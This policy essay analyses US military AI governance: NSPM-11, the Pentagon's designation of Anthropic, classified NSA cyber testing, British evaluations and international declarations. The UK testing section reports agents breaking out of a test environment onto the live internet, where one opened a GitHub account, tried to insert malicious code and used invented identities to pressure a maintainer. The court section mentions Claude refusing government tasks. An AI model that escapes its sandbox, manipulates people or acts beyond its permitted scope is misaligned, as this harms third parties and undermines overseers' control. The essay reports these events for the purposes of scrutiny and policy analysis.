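The directive covers weapon systems, so the most likely military uses of frontier models fall largely outside it, whatever the update contains. For example, a language model that ranks possible targets for a human planner doesn't select and engage targets itself.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

NSPM-11's rule against vendor interference came three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and it reads like a general version of the Pentagon's complaint. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), negotiations had failed because Anthropic kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions its product serves, without claiming that it planned either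 of the banned uses.

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California in August struck down the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law. The court found the designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public statements. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News story.

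The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority did not dispute the California findings or Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In the court's account, the relevant conduct was building restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that the company "might manipulate Claude’s design" to block work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

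By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. It also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them. I think this is the weakest part of the ruling. Every developer trains and updates its models, so on this reasoning the difference between Anthropic and its competitors is how openly it had stated its limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related point in her dissent, where she did not accept that the law covers "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

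The ruling affects Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, and leaves the rest of the federal government free to use Claude. It may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

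### What the vendor clause means for an outside reviewer

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Because the requirement concerns what a company is able to do, a vendor that could alter the system but has promised not to might still fall short, unless the promise itself counts as ensuring this by contract.

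It is slightly unclear whether government approval matters for all of these acts or only for modification. The White House's *Fact Sheet* applies it to all of them. This is also the sensible reading, because otherwise a vendor could not switch a system off for repairs even at the Pentagon's request.

Under the clause, a reviewer could still read the developer's documents, test the commercial version of a model, and publish its findings. But a regulator that wants a model changed has to order the developer to change it, which works only if the developer can reach the copies in question. If the EU's AI Office found that a model gave dangerous help with nerve agents and ordered a recall, the developer would withdraw it from European customers and probably, for convenience, from everyone else. But it would need the US government's approval before withdrawing the copies used by American forces.

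The clause's effect depends on who runs the model. The developer already cannot reach the deployed model on Venado or, by Anthropic's account, when Claude runs on classified networks, so the clause changes little there. It changes more when the developer serves the model from its own cloud. OpenAI has said publicly that it runs its own safety filters in its Pentagon deployment, so it can restrict the system. The clause would require OpenAI to give up that ability or agree by contract to use it only with approval. Under such a contract, OpenAI would presumably need approval before tightening a filter at a foreign regulator's request.

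The US government would be notified of any such request and could veto it for its own copies of the model. It might well approve, since a model that leaks weapons knowledge or has a security hole is also a danger to the Pentagon. If the reviewer and the Pentagon disagree about what counts as a defect, the Pentagon's view prevails. For example, a reviewer might consider a low refusal rate for questions about explosives a fault, while a military might have paid for that feature.

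A developer that ignored the clause could lose its contracts. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, including work they do as subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Complying once with a foreign order would hardly be a repeated pattern, but a company with both European customers and Pentagon contracts still has a reason to keep its European and Pentagon versions separate from the start. The more the versions differ, the less European testers can learn about the Pentagon version by testing the European one.

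### California's SB 53 and federal contracts

The closest thing to a general American law on frontier models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on new models. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.

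SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. A company could not use a Pentagon contract as a reason to stop publishing its safety framework, because it can fulfill the contract and still publish. But if the contract forbade it to disclose anything about failures on a classified network, that term would override SB 53's duty to report an incident there. Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the four pillars into contract requirements, so the federal government could widen this exclusion by adding terms that conflict with SB 53, without California having any say.

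The Act also leaves risk from lawful federal government activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and it lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. The definition matters more than the redactions because developers don't have to document the excluded risks at all. None of this reduces international review, since the reports go to California. But published frameworks are one of the main sources for outside experts in the United States and elsewhere.

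### How the Pentagon follows its own guidance

Where outsiders cannot check, it matters a lot whether internal rules work. The best recent evidence is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. A Senate committee report on the 2025 defence bill had asked for it.

GAO reviewed the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" approach, which is based on a set of ethical principles and six tenets from a 2021 department memo. The tenets include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says the memo is "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that people should implement it.

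GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, and asked an official in each about one AI project. The 10 projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most respondents reported at least initial steps towards the tenets. The other answers were less comfortable:

| Question | Answer, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in using the project in an operational environment? | 6 had |
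| Were the project's requirements aligned with the tenets? | 4 reported a lack of alignment |
| Will the department monitor the project continuously after deployment? | 3 didn't know |
| Would sharing tools and good practice help to apply the tenets? | 6 agreed |

The first row is not really a bad result, because a team that has found no risks in a targeting tool may not have looked for them. The second row is hard to interpret. KJZZ reports that four officials said the requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four made the stronger claim that no requirements matched them. Czyz also noted that some projects were at an early stage.

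GAO picked 10 of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, too small a sample to conclude that 40% of military AI ignores the tenets. People were also describing their own projects, which would, if anything, make their answers flattering.

GAO's findings about the central office don't depend on the sample, and I find them more telling. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its 10 authorised posts in February. Its working council, where the different parts of the department discuss problems, still had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that working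 together could have eased.

The staffing and progress figures predate NSPM-11, so the memorandum did not cause the shortfall. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing. It had done neither by 22 October. Its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

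GAO's domestic work is a useful comparison for international review. GAO got answers about targeting tools from the people building them and published the totals, with no known complaint that this disclosed secrets.

### The administration's case and its critics

The White House defends NSPM-11 mainly on speed and reliability. It argues that rival states are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight and that earlier administrations slowed American adoption with bureaucracy. In its fact sheet, it criticizes NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for fostering dependence on a single vendor. Hegseth went further in a January speech at SpaceX, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

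The argument about vendors is the strongest of these. A commander who plans around a system that its maker can switch off has a real problem, and it would be odd for a company to have final authority over lawful military operations in a democracy. Blaming NSM-25 for this dependence on vendors is less fair, because the memorandum made competition among AI developers an explicit policy, and agencies' purchasing decisions probably contributed more.

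Support also came from outside the administration. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff. Rocco was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that generally campaigns for AI safeguards.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington civil-liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights but gives them little guidance on how. NSM-25's framework listed prohibited and high-impact uses and set minimum practices, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent. EPIC also notes that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Small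 Wars Journal (2026) reached a similar view from a military perspective, calling the accountability language strong and the enforcement mechanisms thin.

EPIC's main criticism will hold until the governance policy appears, but could become much weaker if that policy does follow M-25-21. Its point about citizens matters less legally, because a memorandum cannot take away constitutional rights, but analysts following the memorandum might read its wording literally. Some specialists also doubt Hegseth's trade-off between speed and care. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing, and GAO likewise argued that filling the posts would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster.

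In a change that drew less comment, NSPM-11 omits the third aim of NSM-25, a framework for international governance. It instead instructs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State is to work with allies on a strategy against such threats. The memorandum doesn't name any foreign rules and may be aimed chiefly at China, but read literally it could also cover a European order to recall an American model.

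## Government testing of frontier models and what stays classified

A European order to recall an American model would need evidence that the model is dangerous, and security agencies hold much of the best evidence. Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network requires people who know how such attacks work, and the agencies that employ them rarely publish their findings. A commercial model can therefore be hard to check from abroad even when the AI Act covers it and no exclusion applies. In June 2026 the United States gave the National Security Agency a central role in this testing.

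### Section 3 of the order of 2 June

Most of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 is about defending government and infrastructure networks against hackers. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

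1. Benchmark. The agencies build a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.
2. Threshold. A model that reaches a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean the level itself or the decision about a particular model, and the order doesn't settle which.
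3. Access. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one.
4. Partners. The developer and the government choose together who gets early access.
5. No licence. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

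The benchmark covers hacking only. Chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which the European Commission wants model providers to assess, are outside Section 3.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review window. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), former White House adviser David Sacks calls the cut to 30 calendar days "a game changer" because companies can fit the review in with their other pre-launch work. He also expects the process to apply only to models with a real jump in cyber ability, though the order contains no such limit.

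It is debatable how voluntary the scheme is. A developer can refuse access but can't opt out of the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides using a test "you can't see or contest", which is a fair reading of the text. But the label has no legal consequences under the order, and the NSA can measure little before release unless the developer hands over the model.

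### What existed after 1 August

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which the White House still kept private. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

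Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings the next day. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered model as a closed one (the developer keeps the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials asked companies to submit models close to their release versions, which makes the results more relevant to customers but leaves out much of the internal deployment period, when things can already go wrong.

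The framework excludes open-weight models, although officials told companies that they might add them later (Mitchell 2026, in *SCOOP*). The exclusion matters little to foreign reviewers, because anyone can download these models. Reviewers need the developer's cooperation to examine closed models, which are the ones Washington wants to see first.

Firms that got no briefing may stay out because they don't know the terms, according to Semafor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out formal licensing, but a company that hopes to sell to the government may find it awkward to refuse to take part.

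By the end of August there was no public sign that the agencies had tested any models under the programme. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he had not shown that the programme was fully operational or that any company had begun providing models through it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

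The NSA also uses these models. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. It was using them to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. So the agency that decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking also has a use for such models. Its measurements may be sound, but foreign governments cannot check them.

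### The civilian testers stop publishing

Until the spring of 2026, outsiders could get some American test results from a civilian agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had testing agreements under which the main developers were to supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

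In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing. Gizmodo's account of the story names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, asking them to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He accepts that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology and that the NSA's expertise is critical, but argues that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses. He cites the centre's work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

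Those DeepSeek reports were themselves international review, and the centre didn't need Chinese permission because DeepSeek releases its weights.

The centre had not resumed publishing by November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials said its staff now reported informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

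The government still publishes advice. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists single-use test machines, tight limits on internet access and independent outside auditors among them. A foreign regulator can learn from these practices how American agencies want developers to run tests, but not how any particular model performed.

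### British tests of American models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does the best-documented cross-border testing. It tests American models and publishes part of what it finds. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an average pass rate of 71.4% on the hardest tasks, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is small and may well be due to chance. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts.

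The institute disclosed an accident in its own cyber tests within about ten days. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models got onto the live internet during the tests and targeted real people. The technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, reports 19 such cases in 122 attempts. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to slip malicious code into the project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer.

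In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It would publish only some results, without proprietary or security-sensitive material. Regulators in other countries can therefore read the published 71.4% result but can't rerun the tasks behind it.

No British law requires a developer to hand over a model, so the institute's access depends on what each company agrees to. That access can extend beyond products on sale. SecurityBrief UK reports that the configurations involved in the July accident were not commercially available.

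US officials have no say in the British institute's conclusions, but they can cut off its access to American models. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Read literally, the order covered the British testers. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The administration later lifted the restrictions, and the British institute was running Mythos 5 by late July.

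The June order may give them a less drastic way to do so, because the government helps choose the trusted partners who see a covered model early. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments qualify as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. A developer that joins the framework might need Washington's agreement before inviting the British institute to test a model, which it would not need if it stayed out.

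### What the EU can demand instead

Unlike the British institute, the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to open a model for testing, but so far it has only asked for information.

The office can demand a developer's own tests of hacking ability, but it can't demand the American results. If the NSA has shared a classified assessment with the company, the company can't pass it on without breaking American secrecy law. The office may not even learn that such an assessment exists, since the order doesn't require anyone to announce which models are covered.

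Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code it obtains in its work, so a regulator outside the EU might see little of what the office finds beyond the final decision.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

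The accord sets up neither a common auditor nor a single test method, so each company hires its own auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed that the companies would hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

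Private auditing is hardly international review. A company could presumably hire a foreign auditor, but the auditor would report to the company's board, so no other state would learn the result. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. An auditor without a security clearance also couldn't examine a copy of a model on a classified network.

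The audits could still help foreign reviewers indirectly. An auditor's report is an ordinary company document, so the AI Office could demand it from any signatory that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, if the report is relevant to the company's duties under the Act. A company that expects such a demand may prefer a short report.

### Whether the secrecy is worth it

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test material. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a public benchmark would show adversaries which exploits the government can and can't detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores worthless, and attackers could use any published prompt that gets a model to write a working attack.

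She objects that the order also hides everything else. It provides for no unclassified summary to Congress and gives researchers and journalists no way to learn the criteria or the results. Even staff at a participating developer may not learn how their model scored if they lack a clearance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed parts of NSPM-11, criticized the unpublished framework. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

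The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would probably catch some mistakes at modest cost. But the centres work for the US government, so foreign reviewers would still have to trust US assurances.

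Judging by the British figures, a government can publish a score without publishing the attack. Criminals can learn from a pass rate which model to try first, but developers advertise that themselves. The more serious limitation is that nobody can check a score on its own, so a foreign reviewer needs either the original tasks or a good set of its own, as the British institute has. Suppose the institute found that a model could carry out the 32-step break-in, while the NSA had placed the same model below its threshold. One of them might well be wrong, and the quickest way to find out would be to compare the two results. British officials might hear of the discrepancy through their intelligence ties with Washington, but the European Commission, which has the power to order a fix, probably would not.

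## Summit declarations, UN bodies and the separate forums for military AI

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and on its second day the leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of the main AI companies. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), records a plan to test new models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". The governments also planned to share the outcomes with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The NSA could withhold almost any result under that condition. National security is nonetheless a reason to test models in this statement, whereas most of the legal instruments use it as a reason to exclude them.

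The Bletchley summit began a series whose texts are probably the best-known international statements about frontier AI. Military AI is discussed in separate forums, some at the UN and some outside it. This separation is easy to defend if each track covers what the other omits, but whether it does depends on the wording and membership of about a dozen arrangements, nearly all voluntary.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

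The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Israel, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration does not contain the words "military", "defence" or "national security". It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some narrower systems that could do harm. On a literal reading, it would cover a model that met this definition even if an army had trained it.

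The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration probably did not mean it to cover military AI. On the summit's first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced in London that about 30 states had joined a separate declaration on military AI. The Bletchley governments also left themselves room to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which a defence ministry could cite. But the declaration does not state a military exclusion, so any exclusion has to be inferred. The question has had little practical importance, because the declaration gives nobody a right to check anything. It only encourages developers to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

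Governments issued three texts at the Seoul summit of May 2024. In one, the Seoul Declaration (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they took up the Bletchley plan for testing. Government safety institutes from several countries then formed a network and ran joint tests. These tests were a form of international review, though the first model tested, Meta's Llama 3.1, is one that anyone can download.

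The third text is the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative adopted. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not adopt this statement. The Korea Economic Institute notes that the Seoul statement addresses risks such as AI's use in developing chemical weapons. The ministers were concerned that a frontier model might help non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons. They did not address the use of the same model by a state's own weapons laboratory, so the statement would not cover Venado.

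### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed a separate text in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to assess its frontier models throughout their lifecycle, including before and during training where appropriate. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

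The commitments apply to the companies' frontier models in general and contain no exception for defence customers. Read literally, they therefore commit Anthropic to taking the same care with Claude Gov as with the Claude it sells to everyone, and they would also cover a model that a company trains for an army from the start.

The arrangements for outside scrutiny are much weaker. A company may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. It should then share more with "trusted actors", and the text's main example is the company's home government. For OpenAI and Anthropic that is the United States government, which is also their military customer. The commitments do not require either company to share anything with another state or undergo international review.

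### Paris, New Delhi and the scientific report

The Paris summit of February 2025 was mainly about access to AI, jobs and energy use. About 60 countries and international organisations signed its statement. The statement refers to armed conflict only indirectly, by listing respect for international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) among questions for global reflection. This reference does not exclude military AI, but it has no practical consequence, and the statement sets up no review.

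The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said it did not sufficiently address harder questions around national security. That same week, France gathered support from about two dozen states for a separate declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI.

In February 2026 the summit moved to India. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a nonbinding declaration. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, also lists the EU and the UK. The United States and the UK had both refused to sign the Paris declaration. The New Delhi declaration's seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems. Its preamble, printed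 in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), begins with the principle "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

None of the declaration's pillars is about armed forces or intelligence services. A defence ministry would probably conclude that the declaration was not written for it, but that inference rests on the choice of subjects and is weaker than an express exclusion. Because the declaration is nonbinding, it gives other governments no right to examine any model, military or commercial.

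The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research by independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report covers what general-purpose AI models can do, what risks they bring and how developers can reduce those risks. It addresses national security through misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Because its scope is defined by the technology, it arguably covers general-purpose models used by militaries. However, the experts rely mostly on published research, and hardly any exists about models on classified networks.

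### The "non-military domain" at the UN

UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, explicitly limits its scope to "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". The United States drafted the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024. It covers the whole life cycle of these systems, from before design to decommissioning, and so includes their development as well as their use.

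Resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, created two bodies and limited both to the "non-military domain". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise existing research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

The UN phrase is narrower than the exclusions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention because it doesn't mention national security. Read literally, it means the Panel could assess how a domestic intelligence service or a border police force uses AI, since neither is military, though the Panel may not do so. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles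 and settled for a vague resolution. The resolution did not specify how the Panel should set its rules of procedure or working methods, and the Panel has no equivalent of the plenaries of member states that decide such questions for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. So the experts will probably decide for themselves where the military domain begins.

Deciding whether a study falls within the Panel's mandate is harder for general-purpose models than for missiles. A study of whether a commercial chatbot helps novices make a nerve agent looks civilian, although defence ministries care about the answer. A study of a version of the chatbot that an army has trained to refuse fewer requests is probably outside the mandate. But if one paper covered both versions, it would be artificial for the Panel to summarise only half of it.

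The Panel published a preliminary report about a week before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Mediafax's *Semnal de alarmă la ONU* summarises the report's main warning, that safeguards are not keeping up with AI capabilities. The article mentions no military findings, which is only weak evidence that the report has none.

Two accounts suggest that the Dialogue largely kept to its mandate. Mediafax lists its agenda as the opportunities and risks of AI, the digital divide, cooperation on regulation, and accountability, transparency and human oversight. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a study of the delegations' statements by three legal scholars, found very little in them about a suitable forum for keeping AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, so the Dialogue was probably the largest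 gathering of governments on AI that year. It meets again in New York in May 2027.

Governments' suspicions and priorities are another reason, besides the mandate. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that even AI safety met resistance in those negotiations. Some governments suspected that it was a way to keep the technology from poorer countries, a worry she compared to the one about nuclear non-proliferation. Many delegations wanted to talk about development and access, and they still do. The UN Security Council is not limited to non-military matters, but Dwan says it has followed the other discussions rather than led them.

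### Principles for armed forces

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each has ended in a voluntary text, and each covers the development of military AI as well as its use, though in general terms. The list of endorsers has changed a good deal:

| Summit | Outcome | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
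| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China |

Russia endorsed none of the REAIM texts. The Seoul text was the most specific about human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which may have reduced its support. States that endorse these texts don't have to report on what they do afterwards.

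The United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit, and revised it in November 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Of these texts, it covers development in the most detail. Endorsing states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, give each military AI capability a well-defined use, and test it rigorously throughout its life cycle. "Relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit a capability's methods, data sources and design, so a ministry would have to be able to explain how its model was trained, but only to its own staff.

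A requirement for a well-defined use is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. A ministry could define a use for a system that summarises intelligence reports, but it would struggle to define one for the underlying model, which also writes code, plans logistics and answers questions about chemistry. Testing the system on summarising would reveal little about how the model performs those other tasks.

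The General Assembly took up military AI separately in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which passed by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it. According to NDTV's *Decisions On Use of Force "Cannot Be Transferred to Machines"*, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout a military AI system's life cycle. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and 30 countries contributed.

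The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, together with the Netherlands and South Korea, then organised "informal exchanges" in Geneva in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats the UN discussions as a new forum alongside the existing ones. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that the submissions showed universal agreement that the laws of war apply to military AI. He also acknowledged that states disagree about which forum should make the rules, and warned of competing rulebooks if parallel tracks keep multiplying.

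The resolution covers all life-cycle stages of AI systems in the military domain, and 78/265 covers all stages of systems outside it. The two are difficult to apply to a model that belongs to neither domain while a company is training it and to both after the company has sold it, even though together they seem to leave nothing out.

### Autonomous weapons: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Talks on autonomous weapons are older and closer to producing law. Dwan recalls that they began after a human rights expert reported to the UN on the subject in 2013. In 2014 they moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

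The talks concern the same kind of weapon as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, one that picks and attacks its own targets. Some of these weapons don't use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so the talks cover a frontier model only if somebody builds it into such a weapon. A language model that only ranks targets is outside these talks too.

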